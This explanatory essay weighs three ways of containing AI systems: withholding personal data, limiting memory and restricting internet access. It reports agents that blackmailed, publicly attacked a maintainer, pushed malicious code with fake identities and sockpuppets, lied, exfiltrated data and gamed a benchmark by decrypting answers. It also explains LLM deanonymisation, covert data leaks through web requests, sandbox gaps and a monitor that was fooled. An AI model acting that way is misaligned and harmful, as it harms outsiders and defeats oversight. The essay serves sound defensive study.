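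Withholding facts works whether or not the model believes it is being tested. A company that doubts its training results can keep the personnel director's mail away from the assistant. If the doubts are groundless, the company loses only the work the assistant would have done with that mail.

An agent doesn't always need access to private mail to put pressure on someone. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) describes a real incident involving matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts. One of its maintainers rejected code that an autonomous agent had submitted, and the agent published a personalised attack on him to make him change his mind. Hiding a company's files would have done little to protect him, because an open-source maintainer leaves a long public record, but restricting what the agent could look up and publish online might have helped.

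### Memory and flattery

Stored facts can also influence a system that has no plan. Many assistants condense their saved notes on a user into a short memory profile. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such profiles make models more flattering. For two weeks, 38 students at American colleges used a chatbot in place of their usual one, sending an average of 90 queries each.

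The researchers then gave five models a set of personal disputes in which the user might have behaved badly. Another language model judged whether each answer suggested that the user had done anything wrong. Each model answered under four conditions: with no background, with a student's whole conversation, with a memory profile of that student, and with an invented conversation.

With a profile, agreement with the user rose by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. The profile had a larger effect on these three models than the full conversation, so a developer can't assume that storing only a summary will reduce the effect. Llama 4 Scout's agreement rose by 25% with the conversation but did not change significantly with the profile. GPT 5.1, the newest of the five, showed no significant change with either, which suggests that a model can have a memory without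 becoming more flattering.

Some of the increase did not come from facts about the user. The invented conversation alone raised agreement by 15% for Llama 4 Scout and 9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Withholding personal data would not remove this effect, though starting a new conversation would. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes a neater way to separate the causes. A model answers the same question with no profile, with the user's own profile and with the profile of someone as different as possible. If the stranger's profile produced as much flattery as the user's own, deleting particular facts would be pointless, and the developer would do better to drop the whole profile.

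Jain and colleagues also asked participants how closely explanations of political topics reflected their own views. The explanations moved towards a participant's views only when the model could infer them, and then by about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. The models inferred participants' politics from two weeks of ordinary queries, and participants rated the result somewhat accurate in 71% of cases for GPT 4.1 Mini and 45% for Claude Sonnet 4.

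If a profile makes the engineer's assistant more likely to agree with her, she gets a worse second opinion when she asks whether to widen its permissions. *OP-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for assistants with memory, covers a related fault, in which an assistant confirms something it has no record of. If an engineer wrongly recalls that the team approved wider access last month, such an assistant might tell her that the team did.

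### What each measure removes

The simplest measure, suggested by the blackmail scenario, is to keep mail and personnel files on systems the assistant cannot reach. A coding assistant needs the code and the tickets, but not the message in which the engineer's manager blamed her for the last delay. This measure withholds whole categories of facts, including those nobody thought to mark as sensitive. The assistant still sees whatever people write in the material it has to read, and engineers complain and apologise in tickets too. The measure also cannot help when the job is to handle mail, as it was for the agent in Anthropic's study.

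A more selective version is to give the system only the information each task needs. To arrange a meeting, the assistant has to know that the engineer is free at three o'clock, but not that she is seeing a doctor at two. A small program can read the calendar and pass on only the free times. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has a similar rule, the data minimisation principle, under which organisations may process only the personal data that is adequate, relevant and necessary for their purpose. But someone has to decide in advance what a task needs, which is easy for meetings and nearly impossible for a request such as "find out why the project is late". If the assistant is instead allowed to ask for more data as it works, each request gives it another chance to persuade someone.

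Replacing names with roles, such as "the release approver" for an engineer mentioned in a ticket, stops the assistant from connecting a person in one document with the same person in another. However, a person's role is the most useful fact about them to an assistant seeking wider permissions, because it shows who can grant them. If only one person holds the role, it also identifies that person as well as a name would. Labels that change with every task, such as "person A", reveal less, but they make it harder for the assistant to track who promised what over a long project.

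When an assistant has to read a document that contains more than it should know, a program or a person can first redact names, telephone numbers, medical details and similar facts. The remaining text can still identify people. Most of the office would recognise "[name removed], who broke the build twice in spring", and so could a system with access to the build records. Redaction also depends on somebody recognising which facts are dangerous, and as the favourite colours example showed, those may be facts that nobody would think to delete.

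Switching off memory between sessions removes the profile and the record of which appeals worked last week. The assistant still has the current session, and two messages were enough for the chatbot in the harder of Williams and colleagues' tests. If the assistant writes comments in the code or notes in a project file, it can also read them the next day, whatever the memory setting. The engineer also remembers earlier sessions. If the assistant told her on Monday that the release would fail without wider permissions, she is still worrying about it on Tuesday, even though the assistant has no record of saying so.

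The philosopher Toby Ord suggested going further and resetting the system after each answer, according to a 2012 paper on oracles by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom. A reset cuts off feedback within a conversation, which the other measures don't. If the engineer refuses a request from the system, it has no record of the refusal when it answers her next message, so it cannot change its approach in response.

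If the system is reset after every answer, an engineer has to explain the background again for each question and will soon start pasting in the previous exchange, which restores most of what the reset removed. A reset also doesn't remove tactics that the system learned in training. In the main therapy experiment, the chatbot gave each user a single reply, so resetting it after every answer would have made no difference. It picked its targets from the notes and used tactics it had already learned in training. A reset therefore needs to be combined with limits on what the system receives alongside each question.

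### Working out what was withheld

Each of these measures leaves some text about people, and language models are good at drawing conclusions from text. In 2023, Staab and colleagues studied how models infer personal attributes from what people write online. The models used clues that a skilled investigator would also notice, but mainly made the work cheaper. Jain and colleagues cite work by Peters and Matz in which models inferred personality traits from conversations of only 15 turns. If a developer hides a personality profile from an assistant, the assistant may therefore soon infer the same traits from conversation.

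AI agents can also identify people from text that has had their names removed. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) collected the posts of 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. They had a model summarise each user's posts, removed names, account names and other direct identifiers from the summaries, and gave the results to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent correctly identified 226 of the 338 users (67%), named the wrong person for 25 and gave no answer for the rest, so about 90% of its guesses were right. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars.

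These users had never tried very hard to hide, as Lermen and colleagues stress, so the 67% overstates the risk to someone who has. A test on redacted interviews comes closer to what a company would do. Anthropic had published conversations with 125 scientists about their use of AI, after removing some details to protect them. Lermen and colleagues tested their agent on 33 interviews in which the scientists discussed their past research. It named 11 people, and the researchers judged 9 of the names correct, although they could not fully verify the matches. Redaction had removed the names but kept descriptions of the research projects, which can be used to identify the scientists if the work has been published.

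Lermen and colleagues also built a method that does without web search and compares descriptions with a fixed list of candidates. It works in four steps:

1. A model reads a person's posts and extracts whatever might help to identify them, such as jobs, interests and places.
2. A program turns each description into a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions get similar numbers, and picks out the 100 nearest candidates.
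3. A model chooses the most likely candidate or declines to choose, and a stronger model checks the choice.
4. The stronger model states how confident it is, and the method discards matches below a chosen level.

The researchers used it to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts. With the threshold set so that 99% of its matches were right, the full method found 45.1% of the accounts. The numerical comparison alone found 4.4%, and an older technique based on fixed categories such as city and employer found 0.1%. Most of the gain came from using a model to compare two descriptions and assess whether they fitted the same person.

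The method needs a list to match against, and a company can control access to that list. An assistant without the staff directory, the mail system or the web might work out that the same person wrote two anonymous tickets, but it would have trouble naming her or finding out anything else about her. This protects her from blackmail more than from flattery or pressure. An assistant that has noticed that an unnamed engineer gives way after her third apology doesn't need her name to put pressure on her.

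### How few details it takes

One can estimate how much a redacted document gives away by counting in bits. Each bit halves the number of people who fit, so a detail is worth more the fewer people share it:

bits = log₂(1 ÷ share of people who fit)

Identifying one person among 8 billion takes about 33 bits of information, while identifying one of a company's 2,000 staff takes log₂(2,000), or about 11. Knowing that someone works at the company provides the other 22 bits, and redacting the company's own documents can't hide that fact from an assistant used inside the company.

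Suppose the company has replaced the engineer's name with her role, but other details remain scattered through a ticket. The shares below are invented, and for now the details are unrelated to each other.

| Detail | Share of staff | Bits | Running total | Colleagues likely to fit as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can approve a release | 60 in 2,000 | 5.1 | 5.1 | 59 |
| Works in the Lisbon office | 1 in 8 | 3.0 | 8.1 | 7.4 |
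| Cycles to work | 1 in 10 | 3.3 | 11.4 | 0.74 |
| Has a child at school | 1 in 4 | 2.0 | 13.4 | 0.18 |

The role that replaced her name supplies nearly half of the 11 bits. After three details, the total has passed 11, but an average of 0.74 colleagues still fit the same description, and the chance that nobody else does is only about 48%. The fourth detail raises that chance to 83%. Eleven bits therefore gives roughly even odds of identifying someone, and a few more bits make identification fairly reliable.

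Lermen and colleagues cite an older finding by the privacy researcher Latanya Sweeney that zip code, date of birth and gender are enough to single out 87% of the US population. By the same arithmetic, gender provides 1 bit of information. A date of birth provides about 15, since there are some 29,000 possible dates in 80 years, and a zip code also provides about 15, since there are about 30,000 of them. The total is about 31 bits, and picking out one American takes about 28. The true total is somewhat lower because people are not spread evenly over zip codes and ages.

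Adding up bits in this way assumes that no detail helps to predict another. In a real company, many do. Suppose that 48 of the 60 people who can approve releases work in Lisbon. Once the assistant has the engineer's role, her office is hardly news:

bits added by the office = log₂(60 ÷ 48) ≈ 0.3

The office added 3 bits in the table but now adds only 0.3. The total for all four details drops from 13.4 bits to 10.7, so one or two other colleagues probably fit them too, and the chance that she is the only match falls from 83% to about 30%. Deleting the office from the ticket would help the company very little in this case, because her role already reveals most of the same information.

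The overlap between two details can also make a person easier to identify. If just one of the 60 approvers works in Oslo, then "approver" and "Oslo" together identify her, even if the Oslo office is as large as the one in Lisbon. A program that checks a document field by field would let both details through, because each looks harmless by itself.

Lermen and colleagues found a similar accumulation in real text. They separated the activity of 9,781 Reddit users into two parts, one from a general film forum and one from several specialised ones, and tried to match the parts using only the films that people had discussed. With 90% of its matches correct, the method found 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. Matching often takes many films because a popular film provides few bits of identifying information, and because people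 who like one horror film tend to like others, so a second one adds less.

A larger pool of candidates gives only limited protection. When Lermen and colleagues expanded their list of Hacker News candidates from 1,000 to 89,000, identifying someone required about 6.5 more bits of information, but the share of accounts their method found fell only from 68.3% to 55.2%. They estimate that it would still find about 27% among 100 million candidates. People's posts evidently contained many more bits than were needed to identify them. A company with 2,000 staff is near the small end of that range, so before it gives an assistant redacted documents, it should count how many employees fit all the remaining details together. If only one or two do, deleting another name will not help, and the company has to remove some details of the story or withhold the document.

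## Limiting access to the internet

The third restriction removes or narrows the system's internet connection. The agent that identified two thirds of the anonymised Hacker News profiles did so by searching the web, so a company that redacts its documents but gives its assistant a search engine undoes much of the redaction. Restricting internet access also protects outsiders, who neither operate nor use the system, may not know it exists, and are hardly affected by the other two restrictions.

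### Degrees of access

In the strictest setup, engineers create an air gap by physically separating the machines that run the system from every outside network. If the system needs recent information, someone has to bring it in by hand.

A frozen corpus, such as a copy of the manuals for a team's programming languages, lets the system search without any request leaving the site. The copy goes out of date, and it may contain instructions that an outsider planted before it was made, although the outsider can't see whether the system followed them and can't revise them. If the copy includes forums or novels, it could also give a filtered model much of the information about people that its developer had removed.

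A filtering intermediary is a separate program that searches the live web for the system. The system writes a query, and the intermediary runs it, discards results that break its rules and returns the rest. The intermediary can also check the content of a request, and could, for example, refuse any query that contains an employee's name. With a basic allowlist, the system connects directly to the listed addresses, and only the destination is checked. Open access checks neither content nor destination.

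| Degree of access | Look up a person | Contact third parties | Receive strangers' text | Send data out | Obtain fresh facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No connection | Only in material someone supplies | No | Only if someone brings it in | Only through its answers | Only if someone brings them in |
| Frozen corpus | If the copy covers that person | No | Yes, from before the copying | Only through its answers | No |
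| Filtering intermediary | Yes, unless the filter blocks it | Hardly at all | Yes, whatever passes the filter | A little with every query | Yes |
| Allowlist | If a listed site covers that person | If a listed site carries messages or comments | If a listed site publishes it | Yes, to listed sites | Yes, from listed sites |
| Open access | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

How well an allowlist contains an AI system depends heavily on which sites are on it. A coding assistant has good reason to use GitHub, where programmers store and share code, because many of the tools it needs are there. But programmers also talk to each other on GitHub. Anyone with an account can comment on a project or propose a change to it, so allowing GitHub may give the assistant a channel to a very large number of people.

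### Reading also sends information

Developers might try to let a system read the web without writing to it. Web software distinguishes requests that fetch a page from requests that submit something, so allowing only fetch requests would stop a system from submitting most forms or posting most comments. OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, a guide for users of its coding agent, advises them to allow only the sites and kinds of request that a task needs.

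Restricting an AI system to fetching web pages would not make its access read-only. To read a page, the system has to send a request that names the page. Whoever runs the site can record that request and also determines what it does. For example, the "unsubscribe" link in a newsletter often works through an ordinary fetch, which removes the subscriber from the mailing list.

A system can also send information through its choice of pages. The most it can send this way is:

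bits sent ≤ number of requests × log₂(number of different requests it could make)

Suppose a company wants to stop an AI system from leaking a 16-character password, where each character is one of 64 possibilities. The password contains 16 × 6 = 96 bits. If the system may fetch any of 1,024 pages on a single site, it can send up to 10 bits with each request, so it could send the password in ten requests. With only 16 pages to choose from, it would need 24. If the system can instead write its own search queries, it could send the whole password in one query, since eight words from a vocabulary of 4,096 carry 8 × 12 = 96 bits.

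Someone has to read the site's records and know the code. A system acting alone would have trouble arranging this, but an attacker who has planted instructions in a web page can arrange it in advance. A leaked password doesn't manipulate anyone, but the same few requests could tell an outsider which employee is in debt, and the outsider could then use this against her.

An intermediary that answers from stored pages blocks much of this route, because the site's owner never sees the request. Whoever runs the intermediary still receives the query, so the company has to trust them.

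### Building a container

Network access is only one of the things that engineers have to control. In their 2016 paper, Babcock and colleagues listed what a container for an untrusted system should do:

- It should block every input and output channel that the developers did not intend, starting with the internet.
- It should keep the system from altering its own logs, so that developers see what it really did.
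- It should run checks, or tripwires, that shut the system down if it behaves suspiciously, and the system should be unable to remove them or study them closely.
- It should let developers repeat a run exactly, so that they can investigate odd behaviour.
- It should restore the hardware to a clean state after each test.
- It should keep experiments that run side by side from communicating with each other.

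An air gap helps with the first of these but does little for the rest. Babcock and colleagues add that it is harder to maintain than it sounds, because developers may connect something to work around a technical problem and forget what the connection exposes.

In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) recommend several different barriers, one inside another, with alarms in the outer ones. A system that finds a flaw in the innermost barrier then still has to get past the next, and the alarm gives developers a chance to stop it first. Relying on one barrier would be risky, since they found that every leading product for isolating software had had a critical vulnerability discovered in the previous two years.

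How much restriction a developer will accept depends on how inconvenient it is. *Guidelines* calls a measure light if it adds little inconvenience, such as a firewall, and heavy if it seriously hampers the work, such as limiting output to a few yes-or-no answers in shuffled order. Medium measures include preventing the system from accumulating information about its researchers between runs. A container that is too awkward to use can be worse than a looser one, because a researcher in a hurry may disable something essential to get around it.

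*Guidelines* also defends hiding information from the system, including facts about the researchers and books on psychology or salesmanship. Security engineers usually distrust plans that depend on secrecy. Babcock and colleagues reply that containment is different because the researchers control everything the system learns from. An open internet connection removes that control, and with it most of their reason to think hiding information would work. The other two restrictions therefore depend partly on limiting internet access.

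### What coding agents can reach by default

Developers publish more detailed network settings for coding agents than for other AI systems. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, starts with network access off. According to the mid-2026 version of OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, when Codex runs on the user's own machine, the operating system blocks network access, and Codex has to ask before it runs a command that needs it. In the cloud version, setup programs first install what the task requires, with full internet access and any passwords they need. OpenAI then removes the passwords and cuts the connection before the agent starts.

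Codex can search the web by default, but its results come from an index that OpenAI maintains, not from live pages. This arrangement is between a frozen corpus and a filtering intermediary. OpenAI says the index reduces exposure to prompt injection, but still tells users to treat the results as untrusted. Giving Codex full access to the machine also turns on live search.

Users can also give Codex network access limited to an allowlist of domains. OpenAI warns that Codex's check of where an allowed domain name leads is only a best effort, and recommends a second control elsewhere in the network for anyone who expects deliberate interference. Internally, OpenAI requires Codex to use the stored search index, allows the destinations it expects Codex to need, and makes Codex seek approval for unfamiliar ones.

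Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, is less restricted by default. In October 2026, Anthropic's documentation described a sandbox that restricts access to files and the network but is off until a user or an administrator turns it on. Once it is on, the first attempt to reach a new site normally triggers a request for approval. The sandbox covers only the commands that Claude runs. Claude's built-in tools for searching the web and opening pages have separate permission rules, so an allowlist for commands doesn't limit them.

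A cautious company would want to close other gaps too. If the sandbox cannot start, Claude Code by default runs commands without it. When the sandbox blocks a command, Claude may retry it outside the sandbox. Usually a person has to approve the retry, but it can run without a prompt if she has already written a rule allowing that command. Administrators can turn off both behaviours.

Anthropic argues that an agent's file access and network access must be limited together. An agent with unrestricted network access could send private files elsewhere, and one with unrestricted file access could change the files that restrict it and so regain network access.

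The one measurement that seems to be in circulation concerns convenience. Claude Almanac's *Claude Code Security and Sandbox*, an unofficial guide, reports that the sandbox reduced requests for permission by 84% in testing. This says nothing about how many attacks the sandbox stopped, but it does bear on persuasion. In the earlier example, an operator with a 1% chance of giving way to each request had a 63% chance of giving way at least once in 100. If the sandbox removed 84 of those requests, the figure would be:

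1 − 0.99¹⁶ ≈ 15%

The real gain is probably smaller, because the requests that disappear are for commands that stay inside the sandbox. The operator still has to review attempts to reach new sites, which are the ones she should worry about. She may read the remaining requests more carefully if there are only 16.

### The AI Security Institute's test

An accident provides the clearest evidence of what an AI system may do to strangers over an open internet connection. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran seven models on two hacking exercises. In each exercise, the model had to search a simulated network for a target such as a protected piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* describes what happened in 122 runs.

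AISI had isolated the models from its other systems but left them connected to the internet so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a capable human attacker. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block help with hacking in the versions available to the public.

In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions that went beyond the exercise and affected or targeted the outside world. AISI gives the number of runs and actions for two of the models, and the rest of this table is derived from those numbers.

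| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the 19 actions were part of one long effort by Mythos 5. It searched GitHub and found a real project that it seems to have mistaken for part of the exercise. It then proposed a change that contained malicious code. The agent researched the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, and created fake identities to pressure one of them into approving it. It also sent messages and files directly to real people and left hidden instructions for other people's AI coding tools.

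Someone outside the test noticed the malware and publicly warned the maintainer. The agent denied the charge and edited its earlier activity to look harmless. According to SC Media, it also used a second account to discredit the man who gave the warning. Willison (2026), in *Incident Report*, reproduces part of AISI's technical paper, including a summary of the agent's reasoning. According to that summary, the agent planned to wait a few minutes after its own denial before commenting from the second account, "so it reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated". It then used its first account to thank the second for checking the code.

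The maintainer refused the change. A member of the public who suspected something was wrong ran the malicious code, but in an isolated environment. The agent briefly gained access to that environment. On 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from, and stopped every run within about an hour. AISI has found no resulting harm, although it says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being alert. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI later searched about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour.

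### What the open connection supplied

Nobody had told the agent to deceive people. It did so because it was trying to finish the exercise by any route it could find. It had already learned in training that people trust a second opinion more when it seems independent. To manipulate the maintainers, it also needed internet access, which let it look them up, contact them through GitHub and email, and read the public objections and change its story in response. In the persuasion experiments, by contrast, the researchers chose the target and opened the conversation themselves.

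Babcock and colleagues had asked for tests to be kept separate, and the internet connection also broke down that separation. AISI had kept the agents on separate machines, but they could all read GitHub. One agent left public messages there for others working on the same exercise, with instructions for reusing the accounts it had set up. Later agents found the messages and reused the accounts.

An allowlist might not have prevented the worst of this. AISI had opened the connection partly so that agents could download tools, and a list for that purpose could easily have included GitHub. Letting the agent only fetch pages from GitHub would have been more effective, because it would have had trouble opening accounts or posting comments.

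AISI concedes that its own choices contributed to the behaviour. The exercise was very hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no legitimate solution existed. The instructions also did not tell the agent to leave outsiders alone. But in other runs, agents that had everything they needed to solve the exercise properly still went beyond it. Willison found the result "entirely unsurprising", given that AISI had removed both the network limits and the filters.

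His reaction shows why the test cannot establish how much the network mattered. AISI did not run the same models on the same exercises with a narrower connection. An agent without a connection could not write to a maintainer, but it is much less clear what it would do instead. It might solve the exercise as intended or give up, but it might also attack the container or try to manipulate AISI's staff. The runs also don't show how much the filters would have prevented if AISI had left them on and kept the connection open.

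A useful comparison would need many more runs than the 43 that AISI had. Suppose that limiting Mythos 5 to fetching pages halved the share of runs with unsanctioned actions, from 21% to 10.5%. Researchers would need about 190 runs in each group to meet the usual statistical standards of an 80% chance of detecting the difference at a significance level of 0.05. They would also have to isolate the runs from each other, because runs are not independent if one agent inherits another's fake accounts.

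The test is also weak evidence of how well such manipulation works. The maintainer did not accept the change, but he had a public warning, and another maintainer without one might have accepted it.

### Re-running the incident in simulation

AISI researchers returned to the case in November 2026 in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026). They restarted Mythos 5 just before it submitted the malicious change and used a program to simulate responses from the internet. To the summary of earlier work that the model continued from, they added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise or that the internet was real. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 added, although by that point it usually agreed, when asked directly, that the attack would harm a real person.

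Adding a section instructing the model not to attack had far more effect, but Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. A written rule is therefore worth having, but it cannot be relied on to prevent attacks.

The researchers also tested eight models on 100 invented scenarios of the same kind. They recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise and, when it held back, the main reason given in its written reasoning.

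| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

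The last column matters most for network limits. GPT-5.5 has a perfect score, but mainly because it ran into obstacles or expected to. One of Mythos 5's failed attempts ended when it could not get an email address or open a GitHub account. If these reasons are accurate, a narrower connection would restrain such models, but they might take an easier route if they had one. Järviniemi and colleagues caution that the reasons are only indicative, since models often gave several at once and some of the reasoning was hard to interpret.

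GPT-6 Astra correctly said in 89% of its runs that the results it was getting were fabricated, so it might behave differently on the real internet. The newer Anthropic models often suspected that someone was testing their conduct, which may explain part of their better scores. The study compares models and varies what they are told about the maintainer, but it doesn't vary how much network access they have, so the question raised by AISI's accident is still open.

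### Other incidents in 2026

According to *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in July that agents in one of its hacking tests had reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and the companies then contained the intrusion. *AI Safety* (2026) says investigators found that many more agents had taken part than OpenAI first reported. In four incidents during misconfigured tests, Anthropic's models gained access to outside organisations' systems, including a security company's database. Anthropic notified those affected and agreed to an independent investigation by the evaluation organisation METR. Järviniemi and colleagues also cite incidents involving models from Meta and Google.

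Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have happened if the test machines had been offline as intended. Anthropic is judging its own cases, but the claim is plausible because the harm in each case required an internet connection. Anthropic had also told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, and telling them otherwise did not stop them from using it.

Anthropic's search for incidents in tests with internet access shows how hard it can be to know whether a barrier is in place. Anthropic first scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts from tests that might have been online and found three incidents. It had missed transcripts from other tests with internet access, and in August it found a fourth incident among them, dating from January. A developer who relies on a closed connection should therefore try to reach the internet from inside the container before each test and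 watch for outgoing traffic while the test runs.

### The operator as a way out

Even if the barrier works perfectly, and the system cannot look anyone up or write to a stranger, the operator still reads its answers on her screen. She has her own internet connection, so the system could still reach the internet indirectly by influencing what she does.

Babcock and colleagues expected this to become the weak point. They thought that beyond some level of intelligence, nobody should hold a two-way conversation with an untrusted system, and that at a still higher level even its logs would need careful handling. *Guidelines* notes that few people need to deal with a contained system directly, so its developers can choose and train them. But those few may face very skilful trickery, and the action that lets a system out can look harmless. For example, someone who doesn't know what a cable is for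 may plug it in because a message on the screen told him to.

Putting a monitoring program between the system and the operator gives only limited protection. Anthropic tested new monitors, which review a model's reasoning afterwards for sabotage or recklessness, on transcripts of its incidents, and they missed the one involving Mythos 5. The model's reasoning presented its surroundings as simulated throughout, and the monitor treated this as true. Monitors that could block actions as they happened did catch the behaviour reliably, but they depend on an agent taking actions, and an agent without an internet connection may only write text.

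The engineer's assistant could write a script that speeds up the release, with an accurate but incomplete explanation. The engineer may test the script on the isolated machine and find that it works. When she copies it to a server with an ordinary internet connection, it runs with whatever access the server has, and the limits on the assistant's machine no longer apply to it.

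## What the restrictions cost in usefulness

All three restrictions make a system less useful as well as less dangerous. The loss of usefulness is easiest to measure for internet access, because developers often test the same model with and without a connection.

### Working without search

Removing internet access greatly reduces a model's accuracy on obscure facts. SimpleQA, a test that OpenAI published in 2024, consists of short questions with one correct answer each. GPT-4o got 38% of them right from memory, while a version built to search the web got 90%.

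Internet access helps a model much less if the model searches badly. BrowseComp, a benchmark OpenAI published in 2025, tests whether models can find facts that are on the web but very hard to locate. Giving GPT-4o a browser raised its score only from 0.6% to 1.9%. OpenAI's Deep Research, a system trained to keep searching and to change its approach when it got stuck, scored 51.5%. Disconnecting a system therefore sacrifices more usefulness as systems get better at research, and a company that lost little by keeping its assistant offline in 2024 might lose a lot by doing so now.

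Newer models also gain from tools on questions that need expert reasoning. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, scored 40% without tools and about 53% with them on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields. The tools included a way to run code, which needs no internet connection, so search probably accounts for only part of the gain.

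Test scores measured with live web access can also overstate how useful search is. On BrowseComp, Opus 4.6 twice identified the test, found the encrypted answers online and decrypted them. This raised its score, but it would not help a customer whose question has no answer key.

### How much a frozen corpus recovers

*BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) replaces the live web with about 100,000 stored documents and asks 830 of the BrowseComp questions. OpenAI's GPT-5 answered 55.9% correctly with an ordinary keyword search. It answered 70.1% correctly, with fewer searches, when the search program matched meaning as well as words. A company that sets up a frozen corpus should therefore put some effort into the search program.

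On the original test, with the live web, OpenAI reported 54.9% for GPT-5. This doesn't mean that a frozen corpus is better than the web. *BrowseComp-Plus* includes the evidence for every answer in its collection and leaves out questions for which that evidence could not be found, which nobody can do for questions that users have yet to ask.

*DeepResearchGym* (2025) comes closer to a direct comparison. It gave research systems a search engine that covered large stored copies of the public web, then compared their reports with ones written using commercial search services. The reports were similar in quality, but the questions were broad ones that people had typed into a search engine, and few would have depended on recent news. The result suggests a large stored copy is a good substitute for the web when the answer changes slowly.

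An average can hide where the remaining loss falls. Suppose that an assistant with live search gets 90% of questions right, and that one question in 20 depends on something newer than the company's stored copy. If the assistant gets only 20% of those right, its overall score is:

0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 20% = 86.5%

The 3.5-point drop is small, but all of it comes from questions whose answers have recently changed. In software, these include questions about newly discovered security flaws.

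A recent flaw in Brotli, a common program for compressing data, shows how this could happen. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), attackers could use the flaw to run their own code on systems that use popular web software such as Node.js. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying error in February 2026, before anyone knew it was dangerous, but they released a new version only after OpenAI reported the problem. An assistant that searches a copy of the web from September would find no warning and could tell an engineer that her version was up to date.

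Open access can therefore prevent harm as well as cause it, and it can make answers easier to check. In 2021 OpenAI trained WebGPT, an early model that searched the web, to collect references so that people could more easily judge whether its answers were accurate. But its developers warned that a more capable model might pick sources that people would find convincing even if those sources did not reflect the evidence fairly. A frozen corpus keeps most of the benefit of references, because an operator can open a stored page just as well as a live one.

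### Working without personal data

Personal data made models only about 5% more persuasive in the largest persuasion study, but it seems to matter much more when a model gives advice. *Personalized Safety in LLMs* (2025) tested six leading models on sensitive requests, in areas such as health, with and without information about the person asking. The models' answers scored 43.2% higher for safety when they had this information. For example, a plan for losing weight quickly may be harmless for most people but dangerous for someone who has had an eating disorder.

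These were written scenarios with no patients, so the figure measures how much better the advice looked, not how many people would have come to less harm. Still, it complicates the safety case for withholding personal data. Withholding the data protects users from a system that might exploit their weaknesses, but it also puts them at risk from advice that doesn't take those weaknesses into account.

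In the same paper, some facts about a person mattered much more than others, and a system that asked for the relevant ones improved its safety scores by up to 31.6%, with an average of 2.7 questions. These results suggest a compromise in which a developer could withhold the stored profile and let the system ask. The system still learns something personal, but the user decides what to reveal and the company doesn't have to keep it afterwards.

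In tutoring, the useful facts about a pupil are usually narrow. For example, a program may need to record that a pupil adds fractions by adding the bottom numbers, but it can store this under a random number, without her name or anything about her family. Kulik and Fletcher (2016) reviewed 50 evaluations of tutoring programs that adjust to the learner and found that the typical program raised test scores by 0.66 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to about the 75th percentile. That figure compares the whole program with ordinary teaching, so personal data can account for only part of the gain.

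Memory in an ordinary assistant mostly saves people from repeating themselves. If the engineer starts five sessions a day and spends three minutes of each re-explaining her project, she loses about 55 hours over 220 working days. But most of what she repeats is about the project, so a shared file that describes the code and the team's conventions would save most of that time and wouldn't need to mention her.

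### Working without knowledge of people

Some work requires almost no knowledge of people. Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry (2024) learned to prove geometry theorems from about 100 million artificial examples and no human proofs. It solved 25 of 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, close to the average for a gold medallist. People first had to translate the problems into a formal language, which required them to understand what the questions meant.

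| Work | What knowledge of people adds | What the system would get wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem | A readable explanation | Little, since software can check the proof |
| Finding a new alloy | A sense of which properties customers value | Little, if engineers specify the properties |
| Laying out a chip | Almost nothing | Little, since programs can measure delay, heat and area |
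| Treating patients | What patients play down, and whether they will take a drug | Diagnoses that rely on what patients say, and plans they won't follow |
| Teaching | Why a learner makes a particular mistake | Explanations that are correct but don't help |
| Making policy | How people will respond to a rule or a tax | Predictions of almost every effect that matters |
| Carrying out a vague request | What the person meant | Anything that she left unsaid |

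The last row affects all the others because people seldom state a task completely. If the engineer types "tidy up the release script before Friday", someone who knows engineers will understand that the script should become easier to read and must still work, and that the week of a release is a bad time for bold changes. A system that knew nothing about people might delete the comments and rename commands that three other teams use. The engineer could write out everything she meant, but this might take longer than tidying the script herself.

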